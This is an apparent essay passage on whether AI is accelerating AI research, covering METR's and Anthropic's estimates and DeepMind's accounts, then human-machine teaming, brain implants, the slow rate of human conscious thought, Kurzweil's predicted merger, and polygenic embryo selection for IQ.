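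Her conclusion about superintelligence also assumes that the acceleration compounds. Better AI speeds up the researchers, who then produce still better AI sooner. Suppose the pace of research took a year to double, and each further gain of the same size in AI's ability doubles it again. The next doubling then takes six months, the one after that three months, and all the remaining doublings together take one year. This is how the calculation can put superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this kind of extrapolation naive. Like any formula that ends in infinity, it eventually becomes unrealistic, because companies can't train new models that quickly.

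A feedback loop too weak to sustain its own acceleration could also double the pace of progress. Suppose each step of progress due to people and new chips leads, through better AI, to another half-step, which leads to a quarter-step, and so on. The total is two steps, so progress settles at twice its old rate. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, this loop has a strength of one half, and self-sustaining acceleration requires a strength of 1.

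Cotra's figures are compatible with such a loop. If AI gave almost no help a year ago and multiplies labour tenfold now, the gain averaged about 8 percent per point over 29 points. With *r* at 1, the loop needs a gain of about 15 percent per point. This is only a rough check, because it assumes that Anthropic's index has the same scale as Epoch AI's and that computing power for experiments doesn't limit the researchers. The gain per point may also be rising, in which case the loop is stronger today than its average over the year. But METR's central estimate counts against Naam's figure of 0.1 to 0.2 for the loop's strength, which would raise the pace by only 11 to 25 percent in the long run.

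Tom Davidson drew a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He strongly revised his view of how soon AI will automate AI research, but only moderately raised his odds of an intelligence explosion afterwards. The doubling rules out the strictest claims about bottlenecks, because extra labour has already sped up progress without a matching increase in chips, but it doesn't show that labour could speed up progress tenfold on the same chips.

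Forecasters who accept METR's estimate still get different dates from it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the best human ones. Their full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, gives a median of February 2027. Extrapolating the staff's reports of their own productivity exponentially gives mid-2028. Before METR's assessment, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance by November 2026. The finding therefore surprised people who already expected fast progress, and they now interpret it with a model that failed to predict it.

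### Anthropic's own threshold

Whether the figure is above or below two matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when the automation of research is a plausible cause.

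Anthropic's statements moved closer to that threshold during 2026. In April it said that the speed-up was "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI. In August, according to Benzinga (2026), it said that research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it was less confident of this because models had begun to max out its most concrete tests. The private version of the August report expressed more uncertainty than the public one. Brinsa reports that it put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

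METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Cotra goes further and thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

She may be right, but METR's figure of 1.9 isn't enough to tell. METR compared the past year with an average that includes a slow period for Anthropic before late 2025. The policy refers instead to the fastest sustained rate, which would be a higher baseline and give a smaller ratio. If only AI's share of the acceleration counts, the figure is 1.7.

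### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment.

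The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say the opposite. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that he did not claim the process runs by itself.

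Both accounts can be true, because AI can be a major cause of progress without making it any faster. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort to keep its index rising at a steady rate. Some of that extra effort may now come from AI instead of new staff. In that case, the index would have risen more slowly without AI, but a chart of it would show no acceleration.

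Kavukcuoglu was also explaining a faster launch schedule. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, each with a different balance of speed and depth. A company can release several versions of one generation in quick succession without improving its best model any faster.

The two accounts are harder to reconcile for Argon, the first of those four models. In October, DeepMind credited Argon's high score to computing power and investment. AI may have become more useful in the weeks between the two statements, or the company may have changed its mind. The October report is better evidence about pace because it is based on an index, while the later remark included no numbers.

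DeepMind's steady index makes it risky to treat Anthropic's doubled pace as the pace of the whole field. It doesn't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, because the companies use different models and indexes, and Anthropic may have got more out of AI.

### Choosing experiments

AI would be most useful to a company short of chips if it could learn more from each experiment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight new, open-ended research tasks. The AI being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a coding agent, the same one for every model, writes and runs the code. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts did the same job, at least two on each task, and the AI is compared with the best human attempt on each.

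Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing power to reach the same score. A run also cost about a thirtieth as much. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

But when Sherburn measured the same models by their final score, there was no acceleration, and that measure had doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both results can be correct if extra experiments bring smaller and smaller gains. For example, a researcher might score 50 after using the whole budget, with each doubling of computing power adding only 5 points. An AI that is 5 points better at every stage would finish with 55, a modest improvement, but it would reach 50 with half the computing power.

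Efficiency is probably the more relevant measure for the software loop, because it determines how much experimental work a company can do with its chips. Tripling efficiency would be worth as much as tripling the chips available for experiments, at least on tasks like these. The final scores are evidence against reading the three-month doubling as a general explosion in research ability.

TasteVal also gives the AI its research problem, so it doesn't test whether AI can judge which problems are worth solving. AI does worse at that. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of the 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50 percent, and human researchers manage about 77 percent. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write proposals from the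 literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The agents matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

Both tests measure how closely an AI agrees with people, so an AI with better ideas than theirs would also score badly. They are still some evidence that judging which ideas are worth trying could be the last research skill that AI masters, and could hold research back until then.

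### Felt speed and measured speed

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers, randomly assigning each task to be done with or without AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, recalls that the developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, although it had made them about 20 percent slower.

Some of the slowdown came from inexperience with AI, and the tools have improved a lot since. Technical workers in a later METR survey reported gains of up to about twofold, but METR could not run another good trial to check this because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. A trial limited to the few who still agreed would probably select the people AI helps least.

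The biggest self-reported gains come from Anthropic, where the median answer in a March 2026 staff survey was a fourfold gain in productivity. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that, taken literally, this means the company would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could each do four hours of work every hour. Redwood thought that very unlikely. METR had similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey on the use of its models. In its May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

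By October the figure from the Slack polls was 12. The rise from 4 to 12 could still reflect a real trend if people exaggerate by the same factor each time, but nobody has shown that they do, and the comparison is between a survey and an emoji poll. People also answer for their own tasks, which may speed up more than the research as a whole. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait as long as before for the chips to run it.

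### Why counting code misleads

Companies often report how much of their code AI writes. At Anthropic, the share had passed 80 percent by mid-2026, according to Tom's Hardware. METR thinks Anthropic's pace has doubled. Google DeepMind also says AI writes most of its code, but it reports no significant speed-up.

The share of code written by AI is a weak measure of how much AI speeds up research, because coding is only part of research. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding. If AI takes over 80 percent of that work and nobody spends time checking the results, 60 percent of the original work remains and research goes 1.67 times as fast. Checking would lower that figure. The true gain could be higher if AI also let researchers write more useful code, but the share would not reflect this.

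The total amount of code is a little more informative. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called that "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa tried to estimate the overstatement. If coding took half of a researcher's time and output is proportional to the square root of the product of code and everything else, then eight times the code means √8, or about 2.8, times the research output per person.

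His result stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 for a wide range of assumptions about how well code substitutes for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers move their time to other tasks, and only a very large gain in coding speed could have produced so much code. If it is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, and a smaller gain is enough to explain the output.

This holds only if the new code is as good as the old. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although they worked more slowly. If AI lengthened code at Anthropic by the same factor, the eightfold increase would fall to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate to around 2. Researchers also use AI to write code they would never have written by hand, such as a visual map of a project's tasks. Kwa's central estimate for the effect of coding tools alone was 2.5.

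Kwa's estimate is a quarter of Cotra's. Part of the difference is because Kwa assumed that AI helped only with code, and because Anthropic had better models by October. But both estimates measure the same thing and were made about four months apart by people at the same organisation, so the gap gives a fair idea of how uncertain such numbers are.

Tests of what the code achieves avoid some of these problems. In one test, which Anthropic repeats with each new model, the AI has to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The gain is real but limited to one kind of task, and Anthropic's overall progress sped up far less.

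### What the next year of data could show

Even if METR's figure is exactly right, it could reflect a one-time boost to AI progress, a faster but steady rate, or a rate that is still rising. The table shows the points gained since October 2025 in an example of each. All three examples start from the old rate of 15 points a year and have gained 29 points after one year.

| Months since October 2025 | One-time jump of 14 points, then the old rate | Steady rate of 29 points a year | Rate that more than triples every year |
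|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22 | 15 | 10 |
| 12 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 18 | 37 | 44 | 63 |
| 24 | 44 | 58 | 125 |

The three columns differ after six months, but a company finishes only a few major models a year, and a jump could come in any month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept to its old pace. The unreleased models that METR added make a single jump much less likely, but they don't rule out a mixture. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well.

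A steeply rising rate should be the easiest of the three to recognise. In this example, it would be about 20 points ahead of the steady rate by April 2027, while a one-time jump would be only 7 points behind the steady rate. A more gently rising rate would take longer to recognise.

To test whether AI progress is accelerating, Epoch AI fits several curves to past data, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and checks which one best predicts scores left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but the acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new technique can therefore accelerate progress even if AI is not speeding up AI research.

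To test whether AI's contribution to AI research is causing the acceleration, METR or a similar group would need to know when each model became available inside the company, not just when it was released to the public. If AI is the cause, each better model should speed up progress some months after researchers start using it. The group would also need data on training compute and staff numbers so that it could subtract their effects. The benchmarks need replacing as well, because models already score close to the maximum on many of them, and a test without enough hard questions would make accelerating progress look steady. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

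## Humans joined to machines

In 2026, people still choose most of the questions in AI research, and AI does more and more of the work. Vinge called this kind of partnership intelligence amplification, and he thought it could bring about the Singularity without any machine becoming superhuman by itself. The person supplies goals and judgement, the machine supplies speed and memory, and a keyboard, voice or brain implant carries information between them. A better machine speeds up the pair only as long as the person and the link between them can keep up.

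### From Licklider to Vinge

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) expected people to set the goals, form hypotheses and judge results while computers did the routine work between decisions. He had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours calculating to make six experiments comparable, then needed only a few seconds to see the answer.

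If a computer had done that 85 percent instantly, Licklider could have worked at most 6.7 times as fast. He was his own only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. The 6.7 figure also leaves out the harder problems he might have attempted with a computer, since he noticed that he chose problems largely by how much clerical work they involved.

Licklider thought the partnership would be temporary. He conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and cited an Air Force study group that expected them to do much of military significance on their own by 1980. On that estimate, people would have about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, although he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

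Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, concentrated on the link between people and machines. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) describes how he and his colleagues fastened a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it, to show how much a clumsy tool slows a capable mind. Engelbart argued that people can affect the world only through "limited motor channels", using information that reaches them through limited senses. A shorter version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), defines augmentation as helping people to understand complex problems faster and better.

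Engelbart also wanted the people who built these tools to be their first users, so that each tool would help build the next. He called this bootstrapping. It is the same loop as recursive self-improvement, except that each step depends on a person.

In 1993, Vinge proposed programs that let people guide a computer's search for the best solution to a problem, and decision aids in which the user and the machine advise each other. He also suggested art made jointly with computers, chess tournaments open to mixed teams, and software that would keep a group's expertise separate from its members' egos.

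Vinge's more ambitious projects involved the nervous system. He thought that a direct link into the brain carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick from menus. (A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options.) At that rate, the electrodes might not need to reach exactly the right neurons, because the brain could learn to use whichever ones they reached. Plugging into the optic nerve might allow about a million bits per second, but engineers would first have to understand the fine structure of vision and place an enormous number of electrodes very precisely. Adding a new channel alongside the existing ones would be harder still, so Vinge suggested connecting animal embryos to simulated neural structures while their brains were forming, though he expected no success in the first years.

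Vinge's claim that amplifying human intelligence is easier than creating AI is true if the aim is only to outperform an unaided person, which anyone with a pocket calculator can do at arithmetic. But to be a separate route to the Singularity, amplification must meet the harder standard of a person and a machine together outperforming the machine alone, since otherwise the person adds nothing.

### Chess teams

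People have tested this standard longest in chess. In 1998, a year after losing to the computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which both men could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers had cancelled out much of his advantage in calculation.

The best-known success of a human-machine team came in 2005, in an online chess tournament that allowed any mixture of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov later said they won because they were better than the grandmasters at getting the programs to examine the right positions and at deciding which program to trust.

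That advantage has since almost disappeared. Chess programs are now so much stronger than any grandmaster that a person who overrules one during a game usually picks a worse move. People can still contribute in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the main federation allows computers. But nearly all top-level correspondence games end in draws, so a skilled human partner seldom changes the result.

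Chess understates how much people can add to a machine's work, because perfect play probably leads to a draw, and nobody can improve on a perfect game. Scientific research has no such limit. Still, teams of people and computers had a clear advantage in chess only from the late 1990s into the 2010s, close to the 15 years Licklider had allowed for.

### When a pair beats its better member

A person and an AI working together can do worse than one of them would alone. Suppose the person answers 80 percent of questions correctly, the AI answers 90 percent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. At least one of them would be right 98 percent of the time, so the pair would score 98 percent if they always knew whose answer to trust. If they picked at random whenever they disagreed, they would score only 85 percent, which is lower than the AI's score alone.

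Experiments suggest that people working with AI often don't know whether to trust it or themselves. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (the usual spread of scores within a group) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

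When the person was better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair fell 0.54 short of it. The first two rows of the table come from a set of experiments that used the same kind of interface and an equally accurate AI for both tasks. The third row comes from a separate study of doctors using GPT-4, cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
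|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Medical diagnosis (median score) | 74% | 92% | 76% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task can tell when the AI is wrong. In more than 95 percent of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision. If their explanation is right, human-AI pairs will lose their advantage as AI improves, because on more and more tasks the person will be worse at the task than the AI but still make the final decision.

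Most of these experiments used older AI that could only classify or predict. In October 2026 the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, and 0.35 worse than the better partner alone. The margins of error overlap with those of 2024, so this doesn't show that pairs have got worse, but the shortfall remains even with better AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone.

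Several newer studies disagree with the average:

- In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with the help of a language model and a standard optimisation program did about 10 percent better than the better of two alternatives, the person or the language model using that program without the other. The experiment covered only three scenarios.
- *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 71 percent alone and did better with a human partner. Even a much weaker model, which scored 39 percent alone, helped people to improve.
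- The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses. Groups of several people and several AI models did best, because people and machines made different mistakes.
- *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no such benefit in a contest to predict how new ventures would perform. Averaging in the best human's forecasts did not improve on Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The people and the model never discussed their forecasts, however, and a conversation might have helped.

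The way people work with AI explains part of the variation. Pairs do better when each partner handles a different part of the task, according to Vaccaro and colleagues, although they can't tell whether dividing the work caused the improvement. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reexamined the studies in the 2024 analysis and found that most never told participants whether their answers were right. Pairs that got this feedback did somewhat better. AI explanations were associated with gains when people also got feedback, and with losses when they didn't. People may therefore need practice with a particular AI to learn when to trust it, and a newer model may replace it before they've had that practice.

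Pairs also need to make different mistakes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) works out when a team can beat its better member, and tests the theory on image recognition. Teams whose members differed most in how well their confidence matched their accuracy gained 5.8 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for those whose members differed least.

As AI improves, a person can add less on questions with a single right answer. If an AI is right 92 percent of the time, a person and the AI together can beat it by at most eight percentage points, and if it is right 99 percent of the time, by at most one. Open-ended work has no such limit. The 2024 analysis also left out tasks that one partner can't do alone. AI research still seems to include many of these, since most code changes at Google DeepMind still need a person's help. On that work the pair still beats the AI alone, which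 is what Vinge hoped amplification would do.

### What implants can do in 2026

A brain-computer interface could in principle connect people to computers more closely than a screen and keyboard do. Today's implants record the electrical activity of neurons, usually in the parts of the brain that control movement, and software learns which patterns go with an intended hand movement or word. In Neuralink's system, a surgical robot inserts flexible threads of electrodes into the brain, and the threads connect to a device set into the skull.

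The most impressive results involve speech. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study of Casey Harrell, who has the motor neuron disease ALS. He has used his implant every day for two years without researchers present, and it allows him to work full time. *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice* (Cassella, 2026) explains that Harrell can move almost no part of his body but can talk in a synthetic version of his own voice. In September 2026, the company Paradromics announced that the first user of its fully implanted device had chosen her own words in real time and talked to her grandchildren by phone.

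Published speeds for brain implants are well below those of ordinary speech. One implant turned imagined handwriting into text at 90 characters a minute in 2021, and another decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute in 2023. A team in San Francisco reported a median of 78 words a minute the same year, but with about a quarter of the words wrong. The recommended pace for an English narrator is 160 words a minute. Implants have already passed the average typist, who manages 51 words a minute according to The New York Times (2024), but a healthy person can already enter text faster than typing by dictating it.

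Few people have these devices. Neuralink had implanted just over 30 people by November 2026, when US regulators allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, which tests whether a device is safe and effective enough to sell. This permission does not amount to approval of the implant, as Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Other companies and university laboratories have also put implants in people. Neurotech Reports' *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* (2025) placed Neuralink first in funding and media attention, but far behind companies that entered the market earlier.

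These implants all restore abilities lost to illness or injury, and none of the results described here gives a user more ability than a healthy person has. Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, can move a cursor by thought. According to Vance in *The Merge*, Elon Musk believes such devices will eventually let humans and machines become one. That would require implants to give healthy people something their hands, eyes and voices can't.

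### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) argue that a faster link to a computer would make little difference to a healthy person, because the brain is slow. They estimate how many distinct outcomes a person can choose between in a given time. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

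They got similar figures for tasks that don't depend on fast fingers. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so memorising one takes 65 bits. One champion at solving the cube blindfolded looked at it for 5.5 seconds first, a rate of about 12 bits per second. The rates for implants in the table also assume one bit per character.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Handwriting through an implant | 1.5 |
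| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Speech through an implant, 62 words a minute | 5 |
| Fast typing | 10 |
| Professional play of the video game *StarCraft* | 10 |
| Memorising a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, by another method of counting | 39 |

By contrast, the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit over a billion bits per second, and the optic nerve up to about 100 million. Vinge's figure of a million bits per second through the optic nerve is therefore only about 1% of the nerve's maximum, but it is about 100,000 times what a person can act on. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would exchange only about 10 bits per second with a computer, so he could use a telephone instead. They use the term "Musk illusion" for the feeling of having far more to express than one can say.

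The figures in the table differ partly because researchers count in different ways. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites estimates for speech of about 39 bits per second when measured by its sounds and about 13 when measured by its words. The lower figure is closer to the rate at which a speaker chooses what to say.

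The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Paradromics, which has a commercial interest in high-capacity implants, calculates that posture alone takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, sampled ten times a second. But a knee's position is nearly the same as it was a tenth of a second earlier, so most of those samples carry little new information. Zheng and Meister avoid this mistake when they measure text. Because letters are partly predictable from the ones before them, they count one bit per character instead of the nearly five that 26 equally likely letters would give.

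The limit may also vary with the task. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) points out that earlier evidence for a constant rate came from simple choices between a few options. When people followed a moving target, they used more information to correct their errors as the task got harder.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that every measurement relies on natural senses and muscles, so nobody has measured whether the brain forms intentions faster than the body can carry them out. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that the question is open but gives two reasons to expect only limited gains. First, brain rhythms have stayed much the same across mammals whose brains differ several thousandfold in size. They may be matched to the speed of muscles, in which case a faster connection would help little. Second, an implant that reads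 more of the brain also picks up words a person is only considering or has decided not to say, and someone still has to take time to confirm which of them count.

Sending skills into the brain faces a different obstacle, which Jiang illustrates with the piano. A copy of one pianist's brain activity would have to fit another person's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes. Jiang doubts that stimulation could replace practice, though it might speed practice up. He leaves open whether purely factual knowledge would be easier to transfer. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador was more pessimistic, telling Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering" may get past the speed limit of conscious thought.

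Even if Paradromics' figure of 465 bits per second were correct and an implant could use all of that capacity, the gain over 10 bits per second would be 46-fold and would happen only once. A computer that doubles in speed every year gains as much in five and a half years, then keeps doubling.

A person can still achieve a lot at a low bit rate. Ten bits are enough to choose one of 1,024 options, and the value of that choice depends on how good the options are. A person who picks between two research plans sends one bit, which may direct a year's work by thousands of AI agents. Amplification can therefore keep increasing what a person achieves long after the link has reached its maximum speed, provided the machine keeps finding better options and the person can still tell which is best.

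### Kurzweil's merger and the slow part

Ray Kurzweil expects humans and machines to merge completely. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast that the non-biological part of human intelligence would grow exponentially until it far exceeded the biological part, and he dated the Singularity to 2045. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he predicts that tiny robots in the bloodstream will connect people's brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and that by 2045 people will have expanded their intelligence a millionfold. The 2030s look far too early for such a connection, because brain implants are only now reaching pivotal trials, and only for people with severe disabilities.

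Critics reply that the slow biological part would limit the combined mind. Kurzweil agrees that biological intelligence has a fixed capacity, but he thinks this matters less as the machine part grows. Who is right depends on how the two parts work together.

Suppose the brain and the machine each contribute one unit of thought at the start, and the machine's contribution doubles every year. If the contributions add up, the total after ten years is 1,025 units, of which the brain supplies about 0.1%. Suppose instead that every task initially needs an hour of the brain's time followed by an hour of the machine's. After ten years, the machine's part takes 3.5 seconds but the brain's still takes an hour, so the pair works just under twice as fast as at the start. Kurzweil's forecast depends on the first arrangement, in which the machine can think without waiting for the brain, but a mind like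 that is hard to distinguish from an AI with a person attached.

Real teams fall between these extremes, because extra machine work can partly make up for a shortage of human judgement. Suppose research effort is proportional to *H*^*a* · *M*^(1−*a*), where *H* is human thought, *M* is machine thought and *a* is the weight of the human part. If *H* stays fixed and *M* grows in proportion to software efficiency, the strength of the software loop is

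strength = *r* · (1 − *a*)

If *r* is 1.2, Forethought's median, a human weight *a* of one quarter gives a strength of 0.9, which is too low for progress to keep accelerating on fixed hardware. The strength exceeds 1 only if *a* is below one sixth. A team of people and machines could therefore produce super-exponential growth if people were a small enough part of it and the machines could substitute for them.

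Removing the people from that team would raise the strength from 0.9 to 1.2, as long as the machines could supply the judgement themselves. A company that did this could overtake a more cautious rival. Vinge argued in 1993 that every advance in automation gives such a compelling competitive advantage that if some people are forbidden to use it, others will get there first. Under the same pressure, companies would remove people whenever they slowed the work down. In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), Vinge hoped for something gentler. He borrowed the writer David Brin's picture of computers as an extra layer of the brain, with the biological part supplying desires and goals.

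Goals change slowly, so a person could keep supplying them to a very fast machine, but the person couldn't check the machine's work as it happens. Amplifying human intelligence therefore looks like a large but limited gain by itself. It would probably come gradually, since people have to learn to use each new tool and implants have to pass clinical trials. Growth could become super-exponential once the person's pace no longer limits the machine, but the speed of that growth would come from AI.

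## Biological enhancement and brain emulation

A person working with a machine still thinks at the speed of a human brain, however good the machine is. Vinge's biomedical route would improve the brain, and whole brain emulation would copy it into software.

Vinge was thinking mainly of drugs and other treatments for adults. They would act quickly, but nobody has found one that does much for a healthy person. *SRG 4*, a set of notes from a reading group on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reports that Bostrom thought "smart drugs" were probably not very promising and expected much larger effects from genetics. Companies already sell one genetic method, embryo selection.

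### Choosing among embryos

The procedure adds a test to ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF):

1. A clinic collects eggs, fertilises them and grows the embryos for a few days.
2. It takes a few cells from each embryo, and a laboratory reads their DNA.
3. Software adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants to give each embryo a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as height or IQ.
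4. The parents choose an embryo with a good score, and the clinic transfers it to the womb.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in a 2014 paper how much embryo selection could raise IQ. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) explains that they simulated ten million couples and assumed that IQ among one couple's embryos has a standard deviation of 7.5 points, half that of the whole population. Under this assumption, choosing the best of ten embryos gains an average of 11.5 points over choosing one at random.

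For any score and any number of embryos,

average gain = 15 · √(*R*² / 2) · *m*

Here *R*² is the share of IQ differences in the population that the score predicts through the child's own genes. It is divided by 2 because siblings differ genetically half as much as the population does. The last factor, *m*, is how many standard deviations the best of the group lies above the group's average. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand. Shulman and Bostrom's 7.5 points correspond to an *R*² of 50 percent, far better than any existing score achieves.

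A genetic score can seem more accurate than it is because it partly reflects family circumstances. If prosperous families share certain variants, those variants will predict test results even if they have no effect on the brain. A score that relies on such variants can't help parents choose between embryos that would grow up in the same home. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that researchers therefore check whether the sibling with the higher score also does better on tests.

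The company Herasight reports that its polygenic score for IQ works almost as well between siblings as between families, with effects of about 0.36 and 0.40, according to Aporia's *a new polygenic score for intelligence*. The sibling figure, squared, gives an *R*² of about 13 percent. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the best public score at 4.9 percent, and uses a large sibling study to argue that no score of this type could exceed 14 percent.

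| Embryos to choose from | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption (50%) | Herasight's reported score (13%) | Best public score (4.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 9.6 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 12.4 | 7.6 |

The company and its critic therefore roughly agree that ten embryos can give a gain of at most about six points, but they disagree on whether that is worth having. The Infinitesimal points out that a person's scores on two tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average. That comparison is a little unfair, because test noise averages out over many children, while a real gain doesn't.

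Ten embryos is also optimistic. A typical IVF cycle produces four or five, according to *Embryo Screening for Polygenic Disease Risk*, and the best of them may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Gwern modelled these losses for two groups of real patients in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. With the best polygenic score of 2016, the expected gain fell from about 3 IQ points with ten embryos to 0.39 in one group and 0.68 in the other. A score twice as good would roughly double those gains.

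### What companies sell to parents

Martschenko and Trejo (2026) name four companies that offer polygenic selection: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. Orchid calculates only health risks, while Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ, according to the radio station WAER (2026). *How to Make Superbabies* estimates a gain of 3 to 7 IQ points from a service that another company, Heliospect, offered.

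Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* calls polygenic embryo screening ready, citing sibling comparisons that tested its scores for 17 diseases. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine and other professional bodies consider the screening not ready for clinical use, according to EuroFertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)* (2026).

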